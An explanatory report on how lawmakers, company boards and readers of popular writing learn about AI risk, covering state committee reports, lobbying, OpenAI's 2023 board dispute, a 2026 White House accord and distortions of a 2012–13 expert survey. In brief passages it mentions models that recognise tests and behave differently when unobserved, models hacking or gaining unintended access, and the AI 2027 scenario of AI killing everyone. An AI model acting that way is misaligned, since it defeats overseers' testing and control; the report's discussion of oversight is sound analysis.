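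But other legislators read these reports to find out what matters about AI, and if they relied on them, they would never come across the argument about loss of control, even as something the committee had considered and rejected. Some of the other gaps are harder to explain by the committees' practical remit. States buy software and use it to make decisions about people, yet only four of the 18 reports mentioned that AI systems may not be capable or robust enough for their tasks.

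Migineishvili and colleagues also scored how thoroughly each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas. A report got zero for no mention, one for a brief mention and two for a substantial discussion. On government services, the 18 reports together scored 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks. On health, they scored 23 for benefits and 17 for risks. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture. Some reports did not define AI, and many recommendations were vague. For example, Georgia's committee urged the legislature to keep monitoring and updating state law, without saying which laws. Committees often recommended teaching schoolchildren, workers and the public about AI, and Connecticut's suggested a "citizens AI academy".

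The outside experts invited by committees may partly explain this pattern. New Jersey's committee emphasised the needs of underserved communities, but 19 of its 35 outside participants came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from government representatives and from people at Microsoft and Google. The researchers believe industry had a central role in most of the committees, though they give a full count only for New Jersey.

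By 2026, members of Congress were raising the gravest risks of AI themselves. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's discussion that April with company executives, academics and think-tank staff. Members asked about federal employees who type sensitive data into chatbots, AI-made pornography that uses real people's likenesses, and AI's energy use. One asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but added that the government should seriously fund research on AI safety. A member who hears a reply like that learns that one expert is not very worried, but not why others are or which step of their argument he rejects.

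### What citizens tell officials

Governments also need information from the public. People who have lost a benefit because of an automated decision know something about AI that its developers may not. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines how three governments asked for the public's views on AI and what officials did with the answers.

The US consultation in early 2024, on AI models whose weights anyone can download, received 326 comments. Officials asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia released its draft national AI plan two days before opening a comment period of just over a week. It received 73 responses, more than half of them from academics. The ministry published the final plan six days after the deadline, and Aaronson and Moreno found that it kept the draft's structure and content. The ministry told them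 its staff had carefully analysed and used the comments.

Australia did more. Its two-month consultation in 2023 drew 510 submissions and included smaller meetings and a virtual town hall with 345 participants. In January 2024 the government published a response that summarised the feedback and linked some of the concerns to planned measures, such as a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards.

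Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems too harsh on Australia, since by their own account the comments influenced the creation of the expert group. In the other two countries, officials did not document any effect, but the comments may still have had one. Officials also had good reason not to treat a few hundred self-selected replies as representative of the public. Still, the consultations probably changed little, and the material given to the public was part of the problem. Even Australia's background papers assumed that readers already knew the basic ideas of AI safety and governance. An ordinary person facing 52 technical sub-questions has little chance of telling officials what she knows, even if they are willing to listen.

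During Australia's consultation, a public inquiry reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had unlawfully used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that this made people more willing to take part. By then, many Australians had learned what harm a bad automated decision can do, without reading anything about machine learning.

### More bills than expertise

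Legislators in 48 US states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026, an average of about 28 per state, according to Transformer. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the start-up advocacy group Engine, gives a higher total of more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. The totals differ because whoever is counting has to decide whether to include, for example, a privacy bill that mentions algorithms.

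The growth in state AI bills is easier to establish than the total. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 bills in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites a narrower count, of bills on AI in the private sector, which rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025. MultiState found that only 99 bills became law in 2024 and 144 in 2025, or about 16% and 12% of those introduced. A legislator therefore needs to understand only a few bills properly, but someone in the office has to identify them.

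A member of the US House of Representatives may employ no more than 18 permanent staff, across Washington and the home district, to cover every subject that comes before Congress. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that aides come to him saying their boss "wants to do something on AI" and that they have no other instructions. He thinks technical talent is scarce in politics generally and especially on the right. Members also get help from shared teams, including a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. That team has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019.

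State legislators usually have less support than members of Congress. Political scientists use the Squire Index to compare legislatures by members' pay, session length and staff size, and a score of 1 matches Congress. In the data that Jacobson and colleagues compiled, state legislators averaged 0.22. Many of the legislators considering those 1,346 bills have other jobs and few or no staff of their own.

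Legislatures could hire more people, but AI specialists are expensive. Transformer notes that AI companies offer salaries and shares that Congress could not match. An aide who can judge the quality of a safety test could usually earn far more running such tests for a developer.

Lobbyists fill some of the gap. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by providing research and drafting that their overworked offices cannot do. On this account, a better-staffed office would depend less on lobbyists, though its legislator's views might not change.

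### Companies' budgets and access

Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on US lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $6 million. The total, $48.5 million, is slightly more than the inflation-adjusted final annual budget of the Office of Technology Assessment, the advisory body that Congress abolished in the 1990s. But Meta and Google also lobby on subjects such as privacy and competition, so they spent less than these amounts on AI, and how much less is not clear from the totals.

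Britain publishes records of whom its ministers meet. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author used these records to count 530 meetings about AI across the government in the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI. At DSIT, they found 8.7 industry voices for each one from outside industry. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined.

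The authors have a stake in these numbers. They belong to a community that works with ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and their post recommends that donors fund it. They also invited ControlAI to comment on a draft before publication. They state all of this openly, and they point out that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and does not prove undue influence. ControlAI says its own briefings were mostly with ordinary members of parliament, whose meetings the official disclosures do not cover.

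Anyone can repeat the count, because DSIT publishes its ministers' meetings every quarter. But the returns describe the purpose of a meeting in only a few words, so the ratio depends on the authors' judgment of which meetings concerned AI and which guests counted as industry. The returns also change after publication. In the return for January to March 2025, DSIT (2025) corrected the date of a minister's meeting with a drug-industry association from 1 April to 31 March, which moved the meeting into that quarter.

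If there were 28 non-industry voices, the post's ratio of 8.7 to 1 implies about 244 from industry. Together these make 272, so about 40 of the 314 meetings seem to belong to neither group. Even if half of the industry meetings had nothing to do with AI, the ratio would still be more than four to one. The exact figure deserves little trust until someone without ties to a campaign repeats the work, but only very large errors would remove the imbalance. The count also leaves out meetings held by officials and special advisers, and some ministers' meetings may be courtesy calls in which nobody learns much.

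### How an accurate briefing can mislead

Suppose a committee is considering a bill that would require independent testing of frontier AI systems before release. A company's representative tells the members that the company already tests every model, that outside testers took part in the latest round, and that the model refused nearly all the dangerous requests they tried. Even if all of this is true, she may have left out that the outside testers had only a few days, that employees had been using the model inside the company for months before the tests, or that the model could sometimes recognise when it was being tested. Each of these facts bears on whether the bill is necessary, but a staff member who checked every sentence of the briefing for errors would find none.

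Economists have studied when this kind of silence works. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, a seller who can withhold facts but cannot lie will hide almost nothing. The seller with the best product reveals its quality. Buyers then assume that anyone who stays silent has something worse, so the next-best seller reveals its quality too, and so on until buyers take silence as a sign of the worst product. This requires buyers to know what sort of facts the seller has. A legislator who has never heard that a model may recognise when it is being tested cannot notice that the representative did not mention it.

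Even a little translation can help lawmakers. They do not need to understand a model's inner workings to ask how long the outside testers had, what access the company gave them, and what the company did to check whether the model behaves differently when unobserved. A page of such questions from an independent specialist might help a committee more than a long introduction to machine learning.

Committees can also invite witnesses who disagree. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that even an unsophisticated decision-maker can sometimes reach the right conclusion if the people informing him have opposed interests, because each side has a reason to supply what the other leaves out. This is a better reason to worry about a ratio of 8.7 to 1 than the suspicion that companies lie.

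Jacobson and colleagues describe how Idaho in 2019 became the first US state to regulate the algorithms that courts use to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. The director of the American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurance companies, was central to drafting the bill. He told legislators that the algorithms were "black box technology" whose makers hid behind trade secrets. This was a fair concern, and researchers raise it about much larger systems too. But the algorithms also threatened his members' business, because courts that relied on them would have less use for bail. A defence lawyer told the same committee that the existing bail system was already unfair to people without money, and called the problem with algorithms theoretical. If legislators had heard only the first witness, they would have learned about a real problem with the algorithms but not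 what the bail system was like. After hearing both, they dropped a requirement that the tools be shown to be free of bias, and passed a law that opened them to public inspection.

Legislators sometimes hear an unbalanced set of witnesses, and the imbalance does not always favour companies. When Colorado considered limits on facial recognition in 2022, all six academics who gave evidence supported the bill, and only two witnesses, both from the security industry, opposed it. The year before, on a bill about insurers' use of AI, the same legislature heard from 14 insurance and business witnesses, 12 campaign groups and no academics.

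## What company boards know about AI risk

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves major decisions and has to see that the company handles its risks. It hears mainly from the managers it supervises, whereas a legislature can invite witnesses who disagree with each other. Most directors serve part-time, meeting a few times a year to discuss papers that management has written. They may miss a danger because they don't understand the papers or because managers left it out.

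### What directors need to know

Directors do not need to know how to train a model, but under the law of Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention. Delaware's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received repeated positive tests for the bacterium, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety. The court let the case go ahead. Training the directors in microbiology would not have fixed the alleged problem, which was that the test results never reached them.

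Directors who do receive reports still need enough knowledge to notice what is missing. Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide 10,000 claims a month, and managers tell the board that 97% of the decisions are correct. If 200 of the 300 wrong decisions are among the 1,000 claims from customers with long-term illnesses, the error rate is 20% for those claims and about 1% for the rest. The 97% figure is accurate, but a director will only think to ask for the breakdown if she knows that AI systems can do well on average and badly for one group.

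The board of a company that builds frontier AI has a harder job than the board of an insurer, which can compare its AI system with those of other insurers. At a frontier developer, managers and staff may be the only people who have seen a new model. The board needs to know what the model can do that the last one could not, what the safety tests cannot establish, whether employees already use the model internally, and what result would lead managers to cancel a release.

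### Boards of companies that use AI

Deloitte surveyed nearly 700 directors and senior executives in 56 countries for the 2025 edition of *Governance of AI*. Of these, 66% said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in the previous edition, and 31% said AI was not on the board's agenda, down from 45%. Deloitte sells advice on AI to large companies, so it benefits if their directors think they know too little about it. The survey also asked respondents for their opinion of their boards rather than testing the directors, so its figures have the same weakness as the local officials' self-ratings.

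Company filings make boards look better prepared. EY, a rival of Deloitte with a similar commercial interest, read the 2025 filings of 80 of the 100 largest US companies by revenue. It found that 48% named AI among the risks their boards oversee, up from 16% a year earlier, and that 44% mentioned AI when describing directors' qualifications, up from 26%. These companies are very large, so their boards may be better prepared than Deloitte's respondents. But EY's criteria are also very easy to meet. Companies write their own directors' biographies, and a company can count towards the 44% whether the director it describes is a machine-learning researcher or someone who once ran a business that bought AI software.

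Academics who count experts on boards have had to rely on the same biographies. For *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board* (2019), Weill, Apel, Woerner and a colleague, working with a company-funded MIT research centre, used software to search directors' biographies for signs of digital experience. They called a board "digitally savvy" if it had at least three directors with such experience, and 24% of US-listed companies with revenue above $1 billion had one. A director could gain that experience by running an online shop and still not know why a language model might behave differently when tested.

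In 2025, a committee that advises the US Securities and Exchange Commission on investors' interests recommended making companies disclose how their boards oversee AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Such a rule would make companies' filings easier to compare. Investors would learn which board committee is responsible for AI, but probably not whether its members can understand the reports they get.

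### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was unusual in that a non-profit board controlled the company and had an explicit duty to put its public mission ahead of profit. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its statement, which Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes in *Under Threat of Perjury*, said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

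Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, wrote when she left the board that the decision concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had no wish to slow its work (Fortune, 2023). Many people had assumed that they wanted to slow AI down. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed their "religion" of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members often worry about AI.

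Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* transcribes a May 2024 podcast interview with Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director. She said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as having no financial interest in the company. On several occasions, she said, he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. She described the chief executive as a board's "main source of information about the company".

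Toner cannot have meant the whole board when she said "we". When ChatGPT came out, the board included Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who presumably all knew about the release. Sutskever, who later voted to dismiss Altman, was one of the world's leading AI researchers, so the board had plenty of technical knowledge. On Toner's account, its outside members lacked basic facts about their own company, which a course on machine learning could not have given them.

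Bret Taylor, who chaired the board that replaced hers, replied in a statement that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues. He said a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the directors did not dismiss Altman over product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and others it did business with. He added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. As Transformer notes, Taylor did not address Toner's specific claims, and OpenAI did not publish the full review. But his statement does not contradict hers, since she had not claimed that the board was trying to stop a dangerous product.

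Taylor and another new director, Lawrence Summers, wrote in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. If managers saw it that way, they may have thought there was nothing to report to the board. A board that relies on management to decide what is important can miss a major event even if no one lies to it.

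Witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI have since backed some of Toner's claims under oath. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT's release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis was not neutral, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had less reason to favour Musk. She testified that Altman had told her, falsely, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Her testimony concerned what a senior manager was told, not the board, but a board that relies on managers will be misinformed when they are.

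A jury rejected Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict therefore does not settle whether Altman misled his directors.

The directors eventually got other information without going through Altman. Toner says that in October 2023 two executives told them they could not trust him, and sent supporting screenshots and documents. The directors feared that Altman would undermine them if he found out, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers before they dismissed him. Employees and investors then had little information beyond the public statement. Murati pressed the board for a fuller justification. She testified that, despite her complaints about Altman, she had wanted him to stay because she feared the company would fall apart. Many employees also stood to make money from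 a planned sale of shares. Altman returned within days, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

### What the White House accord asks of boards

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It sets out four layers of oversight. The commitments below follow the text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The dates come from a December White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

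| Layer | What each company undertakes to do | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems | Minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
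| Board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the staff and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

In principle, the last row addresses Toner's main complaint. Directors would receive reports from the people who run the controls and from outsiders who check them, so they would depend less on the chief executive's account. Such reports would have given OpenAI's board in 2022 another way to learn how well the safety processes worked.

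However, the accord does not require anyone on the committee to understand AI. Committee members must be independent, which in company law usually means having no significant ties to management. US law is stricter about company accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's audit committee must appoint, pay and oversee the outside accountants, and must let employees report concerns anonymously. The company must also disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert and, if it doesn't, explain why. The accord has no equivalent rules for AI. Under its timetable, managers could choose the auditor a month before the committee first meets.

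Under the accord, only the external auditor could bring directors independent technical knowledge, and how much depends on details the signatories have not settled. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor and no single testing method. The auditor's task is also narrow. Suppose a company updates its models every month but tests them for help with biological weapons only once a year. An auditor could correctly report that the annual test works as intended, and the directors might never hear that eleven out of twelve updates go untested. To find out, they would need to ask, or have their own adviser ask, whether the controls are adequate.

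Companies can also ignore the accord without breaking any law. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties and names no agency to check compliance. Legislation may close some of the gaps. According to Crowell & Moring, California has passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which covers corporate governance and independent evaluation.

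### Would the board stop a dangerous project?

One UK parliamentarian briefed on AI risk by the campaign group ControlAI said that if a company were developing a system with unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it. That is what boards are for!" García Martínez reports the remark in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* but doesn't name the speaker or say how many others shared the belief. A lawmaker who believes this will see less need for regulation.

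García Martínez suggests asking such a person whether boards always work perfectly. A "no" would prove little, because an imperfect safeguard might still stop most dangerous projects. Outsiders also can't see some of a board's successes, since managers may drop a plan they expect the directors to reject.

But the parliamentarian's belief is right only if directors learn about the project in time, recognise the danger, consider it their job to act, and win if the chief executive resists. OpenAI's case shows that outside directors can miss a major release, and that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last. It is not a direct test of the belief, because the directors did not try to stop a dangerous project. Toner and her former colleague Tasha McCauley concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives",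 in an article quoted in The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Board Found Out About the Launch of ChatGPT on Twitter*. Theirs is one case, and they had just lost a fight with the company, but the profit pressure they describe does not depend on Altman's character.

Directors of an ordinary company could understand a project's risks perfectly and still approve it when the expected harm to the public exceeds the likely profit. Most boards work for the company and its shareholders, who can lose no more than the value of their shares. For example, a company worth $100 billion might have a project that will probably earn $500 million but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that costs other people $1 trillion and bankrupts the company. The expected harm to outsiders is $1 billion, twice the likely profit. But the expected loss to shareholders is only $100 million, so on average they gain about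 $400 million by going ahead. Some developers, including Anthropic, have adopted a legal form that requires directors to weigh the public's interests as well.

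## How popular writers have carried ideas about AI risk

Some powerful people have learned about AI risk from a book or blog post rather than from testimony or a briefing. Such texts reach far more readers than a briefing can, but few of those readers check them against the research. For a handful of these texts, public records show much of how the ideas passed from specialists to decision-makers, and some of what changed.

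### From *Superintelligence* to Wait But Why

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that a machine much more capable than people might pursue its goals in ways that left people no future, and that researchers should learn to control such a machine before anyone built one. The book is dense, with long endnotes, but it became a bestseller. In its best-known sentence, Bostrom compares humans facing superintelligence to "small children playing with a bomb". Both The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quote it.

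Other ideas in the book would help a legislator more but are harder to quote. Bostrom separates risks that build up for as long as people are exposed to them, such as an asteroid strike, from risks that come with a single transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence. Crossing a minefield is a risk of the second kind, because running across twice as fast does not halve the danger. If superintelligence is like the minefield, delaying it by ten years adds only a little risk from asteroids and gives researchers ten more years to prepare. A committee could debate that argument, but all it could learn from the bomb comparison is that Bostrom is frightened.

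In January 2015, Tim Urban published a two-part essay about superintelligence on Wait But Why, a blog he illustrates with stick figures. The second part clearly draws on Bostrom, whom Urban credits repeatedly. Urban retells Bostrom's story of sparrows who plan to raise an owl as their protector, and Bostrom's comparison of inventing things to drawing marbles from an urn that may contain a black one, which kills everybody.

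It is less clear how much popular writing about AI risk influenced people with power. BioEdge lists Elon Musk and Bill Gates among the endorsers of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014. But Musk had said in June 2014 that he invested in the AI company DeepMind to keep an eye on the technology, so the book may have strengthened a worry he already had. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, counts Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the fans of Tim Urban's blog *Wait But Why*. Zuckerberg called talk of AI doomsday irresponsible in 2017, however, so he may like the blog but reject its most famous essay, which is about AI.

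Endorsements can also make one argument look like several. Urban quotes Musk's remark that AI researchers are "summoning the demon" as a reason to take the subject seriously. Musk said this a few months after recommending Bostrom's book, so his warning may be partly based on Bostrom's argument rather than independent support for it.

### A specialist's corrections

Luke Muehlhauser was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on keeping superintelligent AI under control, when he wrote *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015). It quotes about 30 passages from Urban's two posts and comments on each. Muehlhauser generally agreed with Urban and thought the posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject in years. He called some of his comments nit-picking, such as the one that the brain has about 86 billion neurons,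 not 100 billion.

Some of the errors were more serious. Urban wrote that scientists had recently emulated the brain of a flatworm, and Muehlhauser replied, "No we haven’t." Urban also praised the prediction record of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects superintelligence by 2045, and linked to an article that gave Kurzweil a success rate of 86%. Kurzweil had marked his own predictions, and Muehlhauser noted that independent assessors had scored him much lower.

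The most important corrections concern what experts think. Urban was surprised that most of Kurzweil's critics accepted that superintelligence could end disease and ageing, and doubted only that people would survive its arrival. But his example was Bostrom, who, as Muehlhauser points out, is also a futurist. Most AI scientists would probably have said that those benefits were obviously impossible. Urban also judged that more than three-quarters of the experts were either confident that superintelligence would go well or anxious about it. But he had been reading people who write about superintelligence, and researchers who think the subject is silly rarely write about it.

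Urban sometimes chose the less dramatic version. He described one group as nervous and tense, while Muehlhauser wrote that many of its members were 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction.

Urban's readers came away better informed than some researchers about why people warn about AI. He told them that the worry is that a capable system will carry out a goal its designers specified badly, and that nobody who warns about AI expects it to turn evil, as machines do in films. Muehlhauser thanked him for this and said he was tired of explaining it, "even for many AI scientists". Muehlhauser's *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks today* (August 2015) collects rebuttals of researchers and others who had dismissed the risk, and "malevolence confusion" is one of the labels he used to sort them.

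At least one of Muehlhauser's comments now looks wrong. Urban had given artificial neural networks as an example of computer design that imitates the brain, and Muehlhauser thought they were probably not a good example of the insights needed for human-level AI. All of today's frontier systems are neural networks, though he was right that they resemble the brain only in the most basic way. He also had a stake in the subject, and ended his reply by inviting gifted mathematicians and computer scientists to apply for jobs at MIRI. However, several of his corrections weakened the case for alarm, which is a reason to trust them.

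### One survey in three texts

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked experts when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They report the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Each expert gave the years by which they thought such a machine had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that no disaster interrupted science. They could also answer "never". The table shows the median year for each group, excluding those who answered "never".

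| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
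| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The response rate was 31%. Two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences the authors organised or hosted. The AGI group supplied 42% of the replies, and its members were committed to the idea that researchers should aim directly at general intelligence. The most-cited authors supplied 17%. Anyone who belonged to two groups was counted twice, so fewer than 170 people may have answered.

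The combined medians also don't show how widely the answers varied. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, because some experts chose years far in the future. Seven respondents said there would never be a 50% chance, and 28, or one in six, said there would never be a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left these "never" answers out of their averages.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom printed the dates for all four groups and gave the response rates in an endnote. He warned that the samples were small and not necessarily representative. He also thought the experts' 10% chance that no such machine would exist by 2075, or even 2100, was too low. He drew only a "weak conclusion", that it might be reasonable to give human-level AI a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and that superintelligence might follow fairly soon afterwards. But he omitted the "never" answers, and he called the machine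 "human-level", a phrase deliberately left out of the questionnaire because it is vague and puts some experts off. An article in MIT Technology Review (2016) criticised him for giving no response rates, apparently because its author missed the endnote.

Urban copied the survey question word for word and kept the percentages. But he told readers that the question asked for "an optimistic year", "a realistic guess" and "a safe guess". On Wait But Why, he labelled the median answers "optimistic" (2022, for a 10% chance), "realistic" (2040, for 50%) and "pessimistic" (2075, for 90%).

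None of those labels was in the questionnaire. The 50% year is the one by which the expert thinks the machine is as likely as not to exist, but calling it "realistic" makes it sound like the date the expert expects. Calling the 90% year "pessimistic" makes it sound like the latest plausible date, although the expert still sees a 10% chance that the machine will come later or never. The labels also assume that sooner is better, which doesn't fit an essay about a technology that might kill everyone.

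Urban then told teenage readers that the median respondent, "along with over half of the group", was almost certain that AGI would arrive in their lifetimes. If the 90% median leaves out the 28 people who answered "never", only about half of the other 142, or roughly 42% of all respondents, gave 2075 or earlier. He also attached the experts' dates to a harder achievement than the one they had in mind. He defined AGI as AI at least as intellectually capable as a human "across the board", while they were estimating when AI could do most jobs as well as a typical person.

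Urban's date for superintelligence was partly his own estimate. The survey's median answers were a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of high-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance within 30 years. Urban told Wait But Why readers that he guessed 20 years for a 50% chance. He added this to 2040, the year he used for high-level machine intelligence, and got 2060, which he said a large portion of the people who know most about the topic would find very reasonable. The most-cited authors surveyed gave 2050 for high-level machine intelligence and a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of it, so the same method would give 2080 for them.

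The method is unsound anyway, because adding the medians for each stage does not generally give the median for the total. If two independent stages each have a 60% chance of taking 10 years and a 40% chance of taking 50, the median for each is 10 years, but the chance of finishing both within 20 years is only 36%.

Urban supported the dates with another poll, in which 67% of participants at an AGI conference expected AGI by 2050. He called the results "pretty similar" to Müller and Bostrom's. But 42% of the replies in Müller and Bostrom's poll also came from people at AGI conferences, so the second poll was a weak check on the first.

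The survey drew 170 replies, and two of its four groups had nothing to do with conferences. Someone who read only Urban's essay would think that hundreds of AI experts had answered at a series of conferences, that they had named 2040 as their realistic guess, and that 2060 was roughly their date for superintelligence. The reader would not know that the most-cited researchers gave a later date than the group as a whole. Urban warned that the figures were speculative, but in the same sentence he called them representative of "the center opinion of the AI expert community", which the sample cannot support.

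Distance from the original does not explain these mistakes. Urban reports that the experts gave a 52% chance of a good outcome and a 31% chance of a bad one. Those are the means in the paper, whereas Bostrom's book shows a chart of adjusted medians, so Urban had almost certainly read the paper itself. The table by group was in it. (The most-cited authors gave 60% and 21%.)

Muehlhauser told Urban twice to use the figures for the most-cited authors. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-maker that Muehlhauser had by then joined, also considered that group the only survey sample free of three common faults, such as consisting mainly of enthusiasts. But as of August 2026, the essay still had the combined dates and the labels. Urban did remove the words "Due to something called cognitive biases", which began a sentence Muehlhauser had mocked, though nothing shows that his comment was the reason.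 Urban also added an emailed reply from the engineer Eric Drexler, who wrote that the scenario of tiny robots devouring the Earth, which Urban had described at length, "belongs with the zombies".

### Copies of copies

Other writers also passed on the survey's results. The advertising firm Ogilvy reproduced Urban's passage, including its three labels, in a business report. In his 2016 introduction *Superintelligence FAQ*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that "leading AI scientists" expect human-level AI "on average" as early as 2040. In the survey, the leading scientists said 2050, and the average of all the answers was 2081.

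Specialists made mistakes as well. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a reference page for people who study AI forecasts, lists the most-cited authors' dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075. Those dates come from the next row of the table, which combines all the groups. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a guide to Bostrom's book, contains the same mistake. Both pages follow the book, so an early printing may have contained the error, but later copies have the right dates. The error removed the ten-year difference between the most-cited authors and the rest, which was the best reason to be careful with the combined figure.

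The survey also looks more recent than it is. Its answers date from 2012 and 2013, but a copy of the paper went online in August 2025, so a search will find it as Müller and Bostrom (2025), with an abstract that gives "a few decades" as the horizon of concern. An aide looking for recent expert opinion could easily cite it by mistake.

Few readers had a reason to check Urban's essay for errors. Guan (2015), writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called it "a perfect primer for the layperson" three weeks after Muehlhauser published his corrections. One admirer wrote on Product Hunt, a site for new products, that the essay had completely changed his view of the future. He thought 23,532 words were too many for such an important subject, so he made a much shorter version.

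### *AI 2027* and the vice president

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors, including Scott Alexander. It is a month-by-month story in which an American company uses AI to speed up its own research and has superintelligent systems by the end of 2027. The story has two endings. In one, the United States keeps racing China and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and a small group of people keeps control.

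This text reached the White House. Kokotajlo discussed it in May 2025 on the podcast of Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist. Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance the same month, and Vance said he was worried and had "read the paper of the guy that you had on". Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, a transcript of a popular video about the scenario, includes the clip. Douthat also asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause.

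There is good evidence that Vance had heard of the scenario and said he had read it, but much less about what he took from it. His answer about China could have come from *AI 2027*, in which the race with China makes stopping so hard, but American politicians had been making the same point for years. In July 2025 the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, which also called for research into understanding and controlling AI systems, but it could have taken both positions without anyone there reading *AI 2027*.

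Kokotajlo and Alexander were less certain than the title of *AI 2027* suggests. In Metacast's *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a transcript of the Douthat podcast, Kokotajlo describes the story as one best guess among many possibilities and says he now leans towards 2028. Alexander later wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that there was a 25% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. In *My AI Opinions*, on the same blog, he also gives only a 25% chance that AI would go from that level to being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields within a year. In the scenario, comparable progress takes less than a year.

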